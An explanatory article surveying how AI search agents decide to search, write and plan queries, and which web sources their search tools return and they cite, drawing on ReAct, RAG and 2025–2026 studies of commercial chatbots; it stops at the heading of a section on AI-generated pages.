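# How AI search agents plan, retrieve and reflect, and how they treat web sources

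## What a search agent does and what it sees of a web page

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool and open web pages, repeatedly if needed, before it answers. A language model without such tools writes from what it learned in training, so it has no access to last week's news and no page to cite. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek can all search the web in the middle of a conversation. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of these services and found that the share of replies involving a web search was rising on all four.

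With an ordinary search engine, the user writes the queries, inspects the sources, revises wrong assumptions and puts the evidence together (Dammu, 2026, *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*). The user also notices, often without thinking about it, who is behind a page, such as a newspaper, a shop or a stranger on a forum. A search agent takes over the searching and reading, but it is much less clear whether it also notices who is behind a page. This matters because the user may look only at the finished answer and a few links.

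### The loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, boil the agent down to three actions:

$$A = \{\text{search}, \text{fetch}, \text{stop}\}$$

At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (q, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$. Here $q$ is the user's question, the $o$'s are the observations (whatever the tools have returned up to now) and the $a$'s are the actions the agent has already taken. The model reads this history and picks the next action. If it searches, it writes a query and gets back the top $k$ results,

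$$R_t = \{(\text{title}_i, \text{url}_i, \text{snippet}_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}$$

where a snippet is the short extract under each title. If it fetches, it hands over one address and gets back the content of that page. If it stops, the loop ends and the agent writes its answer from the evidence it has collected. The number of steps is finite.

Under this definition, the agent can use only the history and the model's training. If the history does not identify a page's publisher and the model learned nothing about the site in training, the agent cannot take the publisher into account, however well it reasons.

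Take an everyday question: "I cooked rice on Sunday. Can I still eat it on Wednesday?" Suppose the agent handles it in three turns.

1. The history contains only the question. The model writes a query, something like "cooked rice fridge how long safe", and the tool returns ten results. The snippet from a recipe blog gives four days. The snippet from a government food agency gives one day, and breaks off in the middle of a sentence.
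2. The history now contains the question, the query and ten results, two of which conflict. The model fetches the agency's page and gets the full text, with the reason for the short limit.
3. The model judges that it has enough. It stops, advises against eating the rice and cites the agency.

The model could have made each of those choices differently. On the second turn, for example, it could have opened the blog, searched again for advice from the user's own country, or answered directly from the snippets.

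The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and gives the model standing instructions on when to use them. The actions vary slightly between commercial harnesses. OpenAI's tool for developers has actions for searching, opening a page and finding a passage within a page. Claude's equivalent has a setting that caps the number of searches. According to Anthropic's documentation for it, *Web search tool*, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things takes ten or more.

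### ReAct, and the one-shot design before it

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop the form that most builders still start from. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". The paper adds free text to the things the model may do, so the action space becomes $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is language. A piece of this text, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. The harness appends it to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where the model can use it later. An agent that weighs its sources in words does so in these thoughts. In the rice example, a thought might be "These two figures conflict. The agency is more likely to explain its figure, so open that one."

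In the original ReAct experiment, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few handwritten worked examples and did not change its weights. The model could request the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, it matched the reference answer 27.4% of the time when it wrote thoughts between actions and 25.7% when it did not. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against Wikipedia, it scored 60.9% with thoughts and 58.9% without. Reasoning without searching scored lower on FEVER (56.3%) but higher on HotpotQA (29.4%). Hybrids that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over many search-free attempts scored best, with 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER.

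The case for ReAct is that it invents less than a model that only reasons. When Yao and colleagues checked a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing or nothing useful, because an agent of this kind depends on what its search tool returns.

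The older design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced. It retrieves once and then writes. One network turns the question $x$ into a vector, another has already turned every passage $z$ in the collection into a vector, and the system takes the few passages whose vectors fit the question best (five or ten, in training). A second model then writes the answer $y$ with those passages in front of it:

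$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

In words, the system works out how likely the answer is given each passage, weights that by how well the passage fits the question, and adds up the results. It doesn't search again if the passages miss the point. Given the rice question, a one-shot system would have to write an answer from the blog's extract and the agency's extract, with no way to open the page behind the broken-off sentence. In an agent, according to *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), retrieval happens during the model's reasoning instead of as a single step beforehand, so each query can build on what the last one found.

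RAG is also the only design whose treatment of sources can be read from a formula, at least at the retrieval step. The weight of a passage is $p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x))$, which depends only on the vectors of the passage and the question, so two copies of the same passage get the same weight whoever published them. This did no harm in 2020, because the collection was a single snapshot of Wikipedia, which Lewis and colleagues had cut into 21 million chunks of a hundred words. ReAct's first agent also searched Wikipedia for its facts, so neither founding design had to distinguish one publisher from another. Lewis and colleagues did list provenance, the record of a text's publisher, author, date and any earlier page it copies, among the open problems of language models.

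### From conversational search to deep research

Before search agents, researchers worked on conversational search. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri had got people used to asking follow-up questions, but a query like "how long does it keep?" is useless unless the system can identify what "it" refers to. *TREC CAsT 2019* (2020) set up a shared test in which systems had to use the earlier turns of a conversation to find relevant passages, which they ranked for a person to read. Separately, OpenAI's WebGPT showed that a model could learn to browse from human demonstrations, and ReAct showed that a few examples in the prompt could be enough to start an agent's loop. The two lines of research have since merged. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) treats conversational search as an agent's loop, in which the model can spell out what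 the user is referring to, rephrase the query, draft a hypothetical answer to match against real passages, or stop.

A deep research system runs the loop for many steps and writes a long report with citations. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents*, date Google's Gemini Deep Research to December 2024 and the rival products from OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok to February 2025. OpenAI's took between 5 and 30 minutes per report. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. The system uses the same three actions as before, but a report has to reconcile many pages, while a short answer may need only one. By late 2026, multi-step research no longer requires a special product. OpenAI steers developers who want it to its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the reasoning effort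 turned up. Recent Claude models can write and run code that filters the search results before any of the text reaches the model's context.

### What a search result carries

An agent gets a web page as text in a few fields, without the logo, layout and advertisements that a person sees.

| Field | Content | Clues to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The page's headline | Often the name of the site, as in "Claude Shannon - Wikipedia" |
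| Address | The page's URL | The domain, usually the best clue there is |
| Snippet | A short extract | Only names that happen to fall inside the extract |
| Date (some tools) | When the site last changed | None about who wrote the page |
| Page text (after a fetch, or with the result in some tools) | Part or all of the page | A byline, an "about" line or references, if the page has them and they survive the conversion to text |

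Anthropic documents four fields for each search result: the page's address, its title, its age and its encrypted content, which the system decrypts for the model in later requests. There is no field for the author, the site's owner or whether the text first appeared elsewhere. Filtering by code may remove more clues about a text's origin, because a program that keeps only the passages about rice, for example, could drop the line that names their author.

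In practice, the source of a page means its address. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents choose among products, hotels and papers, defines an item's source as the registrable domain of its URL, roughly the part of a web address that someone can buy. This definition is workable because every result has a domain, but it is crude. The domain reddit.com covers a great many unrelated writers, one company can own dozens of domains, and a copied article carries the domain of whoever copied it. If three recipe blogs all copied the figure of four days from the same forum post, the agent would see three domains that agree, with nothing to show that the figure came from one post.

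A model can fill some of these gaps from training. It can recognise the address of a national food agency, for example, because the agency presumably appeared many times in its training data. If a small site never appeared there, its domain gives the model no information about the source.

### Interchangeable sources and absent ones

People often complain that search agents treat web pages as interchangeable evidence. To test the complaint one needs a definition. Fix the question $q$, a piece of text $x$ and everything else in the history, and let $P(y \mid q, x, s)$ be the probability that the agent gives the answer $y$ when $x$ comes from the source $s$. Two sources $s$ and $s'$ are interchangeable for that agent, on that question and text, if

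$$P(y \mid q, x, s) = P(y \mid q, x, s') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Moving the same words to a different source does not change the answer. The text has to stay fixed because real pages differ in content as well as in publisher, and an agent that prefers the agency's page may do so only because its explanation is clearer. An experimenter also has to compare rates over many runs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

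In the rice example, the test would swap the names and addresses on the agency's and the blog's paragraphs. If the agent still answers "one day" as often as before, the wording alone was determining its answer. Song and colleagues ran a test of this kind, changing the source labels on items while keeping their titles and content the same, and the labels affected what the agents selected.

An agent can fail the test and still have poor judgement. It would fail if it believed a blog because the blog is famous, or if it had picked up a groundless dislike of some hotel site. Passing the test is sometimes reasonable, because correct arithmetic is correct on any website. Sources matter most for claims that the reader cannot check from the text, such as how long cooked rice stays safe to eat.

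The above applies only to pages that the agent has seen. A source is present if at least one of the result lists $R_t$ contains a page from it. Amani and colleagues found that these lists are short, averaging about 14 results per query for ChatGPT, 9 for Claude and Grok, and 5 for DeepSeek. The search engines behind the four services also drew on different parts of the web. Pages from reddit.com and youtube.com dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's. DeepSeek received many pages from xiaohongshu.com, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, and the other three received none.

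When Claude answers without citing a Reddit thread, it had no thread to accept or reject, so the missing citation is not evidence that the model distrusts Reddit. Citations alone don't show whether an agent rejected a source or never received it, so anyone studying how an agent treats its sources also needs the result lists. Developers who use OpenAI's tool can request the complete list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites.

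## Deciding to search and writing the queries

Before reading anything, the model decides whether to search and what to search for. What enters the agent's history depends on both choices.

### Whether to search

A search takes time and money, and it can make the answer worse. *AdaSearch* (2025) counts a search as needed if the model gets the question wrong from memory, and unneeded if it gets it right. Search-R1, an agent that learned to search by reinforcement learning, searched on every test question, including the 27.6% that it could have answered from memory. *SAAS* (2026) attributes this excess searching to training that rewards only a correct final answer.

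However, the standard doesn't account for the value of having a source. An answer from memory doesn't come with one, so a person asking about old rice has nothing to check, even if the answer is right. A search may therefore be worth making even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

Some questions are unanswerable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Who will be the president of the United States in 2075?" In its experiments, search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. The problem was worse when the search results were noisy, and it compounded over the turns of a conversation. Models declined these questions far more reliably when the results contained evidence against an answer.

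### How four chatbots decide

The most useful evidence on commercial agents comes from a two-part study by Amani and colleagues. For the first part, they recruited chatbot users who used their right under European data-protection law to request their own chat histories and then donated them. About half of the 613 donors used ChatGPT, and their conversations make up 84% of the total.

People ask different chatbots different things, so donated conversations show real use but are a poor way to compare models. For the second part, the researchers took 1,000 opening messages without personal information from the ChatGPT conversations and sent each one to four models through the companies' developer interfaces. Half of these messages had originally triggered a search and half had not. The resulting search rates show how the models differ, but not how often an everyday question leads to a search.

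The factuality scores below run from 1 to 5 and come from another language model acting as judge.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

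How often assistants search varies widely, even for identical questions. The rate is also not fixed by brand. In the donated conversations, Claude searched least, on 2.6% of turns, compared with 6.1% for ChatGPT. The subject matters a good deal, as questions about travel, weather and shopping often led to searches, while those about mathematics and programming seldom did. The harness and model version also differ.

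Amani and colleagues swapped search instructions among three OpenAI models to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. They used system prompts, the standing text a company puts ahead of every conversation, which outsiders had extracted and published. The text for o4-mini encourages searching, with the line "Err on the side of over-browsing". The text for GPT-5.3-chat lists nine triggers for searching, such as high stakes or fast-changing facts, and excludes greetings, translation and most creative writing. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 with its own instructions and on 169 with o4-mini's. The model mattered more than the harness, at least among these three. The swap included no Claude models, so it can't explain the gap between GPT and Claude.

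Searching clearly helped three of the four models. With search, Claude's answers became slightly more complete (3.47 against 3.30) but slightly less factual. A plausible reason is that Claude searched on so many prompts that a large share needed no search, while GPT-5.3-chat searched only on questions where its memory was weak. Claude's small drop in factuality is weak evidence, because the judge's factuality score was within one point of the human raters' median on only 67% of the 30 answers checked.

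Amani and colleagues also conclude that the models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, because the prompts without a search got the highest scores. The scores don't quite establish this, since those prompts may have been easier and nobody forced a search on them to see whether the answers would improve.

### From a conversation to a query that stands alone

Once the model has decided to search, it needs a query that a search engine can use. Follow-up questions usually don't work as queries, and *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) gives two reasons: anaphora, where a word such as "it" refers to something mentioned earlier, and ellipsis, where the speaker leaves words out. For example, the person with the leftover rice might next write, "And if I freeze it?" Here "it" means the cooked rice, and the missing part is something like "how long will it keep".

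*Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2020) defines the task as rewriting a follow-up question so that it is clear without the conversation and has the same correct answer as the original question has in context. In a conversation about Xi'an, "What is its GDP?" becomes "What is the GDP of Xi'an?"

Early systems did this with a separate model. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) describes rewriters from 2018 that treated the task much like translation, taking in the conversation and producing a complete question. To get training examples, researchers rewrote the follow-ups in an existing set of conversations by hand, creating a dataset named CANARD. *BERT Embeddings Can Track Context in Conversational Search* (2021) recounts two ways of building on this work. One fine-tuned T5, a Google text model, on the human rewrites. The other only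 classified which words from earlier turns to add to the query. For the rice follow-up, adding words might give "and if I freeze it cooked rice", which is ungrammatical but good enough for a keyword search. A full rewrite would give "How long does cooked rice keep in the freezer?"

Larger language models could do this rewriting from a written instruction. *CHIQ* (2024) has a model check whether the user has changed the subject, then summarise the history, and then write a query. Without the first check, "cooked rice" could end up in a query about train times. *ConvSearch-R1* (2025) trains a model to reason about references and omissions before it writes the query. A prompt in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) includes a harder case than an unclear "it". A user asks "who takes photos of planes in the air" and then objects, "No, I meant photos in the air." The rewriter has to drop the objection,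 keep the correction and add nothing else, so the right query is "Who takes photos of airplanes while they are in the air?"

In today's agents, the model that holds the conversation usually also writes the queries, and it can draw on earlier results as well as earlier turns. The agent in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* can resolve "it" from the conversation alone, but when it rephrases a query it can also use terms from passages it has already retrieved. If the first results on rice mention *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that survives cooking, the next query can include that name and will probably return more technical pages. Searching with a hypothetical answer is riskier, because a draft containing "four days" may retrieve pages that give the same figure.

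Agents shorten users' prompts heavily when they rewrite them as queries. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. The rewrite can drop a request for a particular source. If the user asks "What does the food agency say about freezing it?" and the agent searches for "freeze cooked rice how long", the query is clear and on topic but wrong by the 2020 definition, because a blog's advice may differ from the agency's.

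### One query at a time, several at once, or a plan

Many questions need more than one query. To answer "Which European country gives the strictest advice on leftover rice, and who wrote it?", an agent can look up the countries in any order, or all together, but it can't look for the author until it has found the country. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls requirements parallel when they can be searched in any order and sequential when one depends on the result of another. The best way to search depends largely on the mix of the two.

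Refining one query at a time suits sequential questions, because each query can use what the last one found. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) argues for this approach over splitting a topic into independent parts at the start and investigating them separately. It reports a leading score on a benchmark of research reports and cites a finding that sequential methods beat parallel ones in 95.6% of configurations. However, that finding is about voting among separate attempts at an answer, not dividing up a search.

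An agent that follows a single line of search may settle on a direction too early. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, found that agents often met several plausible directions near the start, followed one before comparing them, and then made searches that reinforced it. They propose having the agent write down several hypotheses and explore each in a short branch before choosing. This raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7 to 60.0 on a set of hard browsing questions.

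The clearest advantage of sending several queries at once is lower cost. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check. With one tool call per step, it answered 66% correctly, at a cost of $102.50 and an average of 25 minutes per question. With three calls per step, it answered 68% correctly, for $65.70 and in 15 minutes. Taking fewer steps saves money because the model rereads its whole history at every step. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using about eleven searches per question with each. The agent they trained to search in parallel got 51.3% right and the sequential one 47.3%, a difference of six questions out of 150.

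Searching widely may also turn up a better source. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the share of parliamentary seats that women held in Northern Africa in 2021, "according to United Nations data". An agent that made one call per step took 22.25% from a database. An agent that made parallel calls found several sources and chose the UN's Statistical Yearbook, which gives 24.3%. Lin and colleagues call the database unofficial, although the first agent's answer describes it as the UN's. Either way, the second agent could compare publishers only because it had found more than one. The researchers picked this single case by hand, so it shows how searching widely can help but not how often it does.

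More queries are not always better. With a limit of 100 steps, GPT-5 scored 66% with one call per step but 60% with five. *Argus* (2026) notes that independent searches often duplicate each other's evidence, and proposes a coordinator that identifies the missing evidence and sends queries for it. In *QREF* (2026), having GPT-5.2 write the queries gave the best scores, largely because it wrote many more of them, but this also brought in more irrelevant results.

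Planning first is meant to prevent such overlap and to ensure that every part of the question is searched. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) uses an opening prompt for a set of queries that each target a different part. *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller planner for finding training datasets. For a request about Python coding instructions, the planner writes one query for the subject and another for the format, and keeps the user's original wording as a third. The third query guards against results that match only one part of the request, such as a collection of Python code or an unrelated collection of instructions. Removing the planner lowered ranking quality by 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the component that reviews the results and sends the plan back for repair lowered it by 0.149, so the plan appears to contribute less than the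 checking.

The approaches combine well. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-5 to start with three calls per step and narrow to one, it scored 74%, the best of their schedules. The reverse order scored worst, at 63%. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) plans, runs the sub-tasks in parallel and revises the plan at intervals. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT and Grok often sent several queries in a round, while Claude sent one at a time. Grok also sent one at a time through the developers' interface, which suggests that the harness strongly influences this behaviour. The training experiment in *CHART* supports this. An agent that had learned to search in parallel did so on 91% of turns under its training instructions, but on only 2% under instructions that didn't mention parallel search.

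### Tracing a query to its origin

Amani and colleagues found that an agent's first queries take most of their words from the conversation. Later queries can also draw on search results, though the results supplied only a small share of the new words on ChatGPT and Claude, and a much larger share on Grok. Queries also grew more specific with each round, as the agents added dates, places and names. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) describes a less orderly pattern in other agents, which alternated between large rewrites and queries they had already sent. They repeated themselves more from the third round on, probably because they were stuck.

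SearchAtlas goes further and traces every query in a run. Sang and colleagues turn the log into a graph whose points are the user's question, each query with its results, the model's prior knowledge and the final answer. An arrow into a query shows what contributed to it:

- a requirement in the user's question
- evidence that an earlier query retrieved
- an earlier search that failed or fell short
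- the model's memory, when a specific term or assumption has no visible source in the log

In the rice example, a search for "*Bacillus cereus* cooked rice" gets an arrow from the earlier query if one of that query's results named the bacterium. Otherwise, the arrow comes from memory. A program does the mechanical part and a language model attributes the rest. The resulting graphs agree well with graphs that people drew by hand (an $F_1$ score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). In the 100 hand-checked graphs, 71% of the arrows stood for retrieved evidence and 9% for memory. The method uses only the log, so a model that remembers a fact without writing it down and then finds it in a result will appear to have relied on the result.

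Sang and colleagues scored 1,350 runs by five agents on how well the evidence fitted the question and how much the answer depended on memory. On one benchmark of parallel questions, the score without the memory measure ranked a correct run above an incorrect one 78% of the time. Including reliance on memory in the queries that directly supported the answer raised this to 84%, but including it for the whole run didn't help. Relying on memory seems to do little harm in exploratory queries. On a small set of parallel questions from another benchmark, however, runs that relied more on memory were more often right.

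Memory does the most damage when the agent uses it to decide which answer to look for. In one run, the agent linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without any evidence, then kept searching for facts about them even though some of what it found contradicted the question. SearchAtlas gave this run a high score because the searches were consistent with each other, although they were based on the wrong answer.

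An agent can also have a source in mind. When looking for advice on rice, it may put the food agency's name in the query or go directly to an address it remembers. If an agent opens an address that none of its searches returned, SearchAtlas records a contribution from prior knowledge, because the model has probably built the address itself. But the page it reaches is still real evidence, so this measure counts both unverified facts and well-aimed visits to an official site as prior knowledge.

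An agent that goes directly to a known source can reach the agency even if the search tool ranks it low or leaves it out. But it can do this only for publishers it learned about in training, which presumably favours the famous ones, and it may never see a smaller site that contradicts them. Going directly to a source also complicates the test for interchangeable sources, which swaps the names on pages already in the history. An agent that searched for the agency by name chose its source before those pages arrived, so it could pass the test without consulting any other source.

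## Which sources the search tool puts before the agent

An agent that searches for the food agency by name still needs the search tool to return the agency's page. The tool picks its results before the model reads a word of them, and the model can weigh only what it gets. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, separates this stage from the others with a simple product. For a source $s$,

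$$P(s \text{ cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(s \text{ returned} \mid \text{search}) \times P(s \text{ cited} \mid s \text{ returned})$$

Suppose an agent searches in 80% of its runs on the rice question, the tool returns the agency's page in 25% of those runs, and the agent cites the page 90% of the time when it gets it. The agency then appears in only 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 18% of answers, although the agent nearly always cites it when it has the chance. The middle factor is source presence. (The product leaves out addresses that a model cites from memory, which Amani and colleagues put at about 5% of citations or less.)

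### Where a source can drop out

A search tool normally looks through an index, a stored collection of pages that a program called a crawler has gathered. A page is missing from the index if the crawler hasn't found it or the publisher blocks the crawler.

Publishers use a file called robots.txt to tell named crawlers which pages not to visit. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the large AI companies now use separate crawler names for separate jobs. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot collects pages for search, GPTBot collects training data, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user asks for it. A newspaper can therefore refuse to supply training data and still appear in search results. However, robots.txt is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it. A site's firewall can also block a crawler that the file allows.

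How often websites block AI crawlers depends on what they publish. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, read the files of 569 startup websites in October 2026. Only 3 sites blocked an AI search crawler and 18 blocked a training crawler, as expected for companies that want customers to find them. News publishers have more to protect. They began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023 and do so much more often than retailers or other information sites, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025).

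Reputable news sites also seem to block AI crawlers more often. Among sites with a robots.txt file, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 61.3% of the reputable ones named at least one AI crawler, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. Blocking may therefore remove good sources more often than bad ones. How much this affects search agents depends on which crawlers the files name, because a site that blocks only GPTBot can still appear in ChatGPT's results.

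Google gives publishers one setting, Google-Extended, for both the training of future Gemini models and the use of their pages to support Gemini's answers, so they can't block one without blocking the other. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. All 21 block Google-Extended, but Google Search and AI Overviews each drew on every one of them for at least 20 queries.

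Sites that block the setting also appeared less often in AI Overviews, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues accounted for differences in the sites' popularity and subject matter. But publishers that block it may differ in other ways, such as charging readers for access, so the setting may not be the cause of the gap.

A page in the index still has to rank near the top for an agent to see it. The chatbots that Amani and colleagues studied received only 5 to 14 results per query. The total per user prompt was about 43 results for ChatGPT, 41 for Grok, 17 for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek. Most agents therefore never see a page that ranks twentieth for every query, just as they never see a page that its publisher has blocked.

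A product doesn't benefit much at this stage from being familiar to the model. Martinez describes a study by Sharma of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them 3.32% of the time when asked only for products of that type.

An agent may skip a page that appears in the search results because of its snippet. For example, if the snippet for an agency's page ends before the recommended limit appears, the agent may open a recipe blog instead.

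### The same agent with different search tools

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested whether search tools are interchangeable, as builders often assume. It gave one agent, built on GPT-5.4, three commercial tools in turn (Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl), and kept the model, its instructions and the program for opening pages the same. The agent answered 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a benchmark whose questions tend to bring up conflicting or unhelpful results. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each result contained enough evidence for the right answer. Result lengths are measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

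| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with enough evidence in the result lists | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Further questions with enough evidence in an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Median length of the results per question, in tokens | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

Although the scores are almost the same, Brave's result lists contained enough evidence for the right answer on nearly twice as many questions as the others' did, partly because Brave supplies more text. Per thousand tokens, Brave returned 0.113 supporting results, Firecrawl 0.099 and Tavily 0.057.

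The agent also got different questions right with each tool. It answered 10 correctly with all three and 44 with at least one. Running the agent three times with a single tool would probably produce some of this variation, so the difference between 26 and 44 overstates what a builder would gain by combining tools. Similar scores also don't prove that the tools are equally good, because with only 100 questions, the data are compatible with a gap of nine questions in either direction between Brave and Tavily.

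An agent can receive the evidence it needs and still answer wrongly. Depending on the tool, the agent gave wrong answers to 53 to 57 of the questions even though the wording of the right answer appeared somewhere in the text it had received. Matching words is only a rough test of whether the agent had the evidence, because the same name or number can appear in an irrelevant passage.

The choice of search tool did change the score in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), which tested an agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent solved 57.0% of the tasks with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. Tavily led partly because it also supplied an answer to each query, which a language model had written from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh had switched this feature off.

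Such a summary may raise accuracy, but it means the search tool does some of the weighing of sources. If the tool's model combines the blog's and the agency's figures into "one to four days", the agent may never detect that the two publishers disagreed.

### A few familiar sites and a long tail

In the conversations Amani and colleagues collected, ten sites supplied 21.3% of the results ChatGPT received and 32.3% of Grok's. Claude received nothing from Reddit or YouTube. The reason can't be determined from the results alone, because a publisher's block, a gap in the index and a deliberate filter would all look the same.

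Concentration also varied with how the models were accessed. Through the API, the top ten sites supplied 47.8% of the results for OpenAI's model and 29% for Grok's. The OpenAI figure is based on only 140 prompts that led to a search, so a few popular topics could account for much of the increase.

Besides familiar sites, agents cite many others only rarely. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the pages that each cited. Twenty-five sites received 23.8% of the citations. Of the remaining sites, 59.1% were cited only once, and these are the sites a model is least likely to know from training.

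### AI answers and ordinary search results

Several studies compare the sources of AI answers with what a person would find on Google. They mostly use Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of different sources in both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists have a similarity of 1. If two lists of ten sites share three, they contain 17 different sites in total, so their similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18.

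Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked four AI services 1,000 ranking questions, such as which smartphones are best, and compared the sites they cited with Google's top ten results. The average similarity was 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.13 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.15 for Perplexity Sonar Pro. For at least half of the questions, GPT-4o cited none of the sites in Google's top ten.

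The services also drew on different kinds of site. On 300 questions about consumer electronics, social media and forums made up 34% of Google's sources but only 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites made up 41% of Google's sources, 57% of GPT-4o's and 65% of Claude's.

Chen and colleagues compared citations with search results, so their figures reflect both which sources the search tool returned and which of those the model cited. Claude's 1% could be because the model avoids citing forums or because its search tool rarely returns them. The second explanation is plausible because Reddit is absent from Claude's results in the donated conversations.

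Services from a single company can differ just as much. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages and found a similarity of 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google's first page of results, 0.16 between Gemini and Google, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Random variation explains only part of this, because when they ran the same query twice, the similarity was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

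Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which 27% of the sites in AI Overviews were not even in Google's top 100 results.

AI Overviews drew on YouTube, which Google owns, for a share of queries 17 percentage points higher than ordinary results did, and on Reddit for a share 28 points lower. Both AI services used popular sites, government sites and educational sites less often than ordinary search did. When Grossman and colleagues asked what individual US politicians were known for, the share of queries that returned congress.gov was 47 points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary search.

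Less official sources are not necessarily much less reliable. For the political questions, Grossman and colleagues looked up the sources in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the credibility of news sites and covered about half of the sources. The share with a medium or low rating was 10.6% for Google Search, 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini.

Even the app and website of the same service can draw on different sources. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, sent 614 queries to the app and website of each of four Chinese services, three times each. They pooled the three runs before comparing the cited sources, which reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't eliminate it.

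| Service | Similarity of pages, app and website | Similarity of sites, app and website |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.408 | 0.507 |
| Doubao | 0.310 | 0.505 |
| Tencent Yuanbao | 0.097 | 0.299 |
| Qwen | 0.014 | 0.190 |

Qwen's app cited about half as many sources per answer as its website (11 against 20), so the two lists couldn't match fully. But when Zhen and colleagues cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one, the similarity by site stayed at 0.19. A finding about Qwen's sources may therefore apply only to the version the researchers used. Zhen and colleagues work for commercial firms in Beijing.

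### AI-generated pages among the sources

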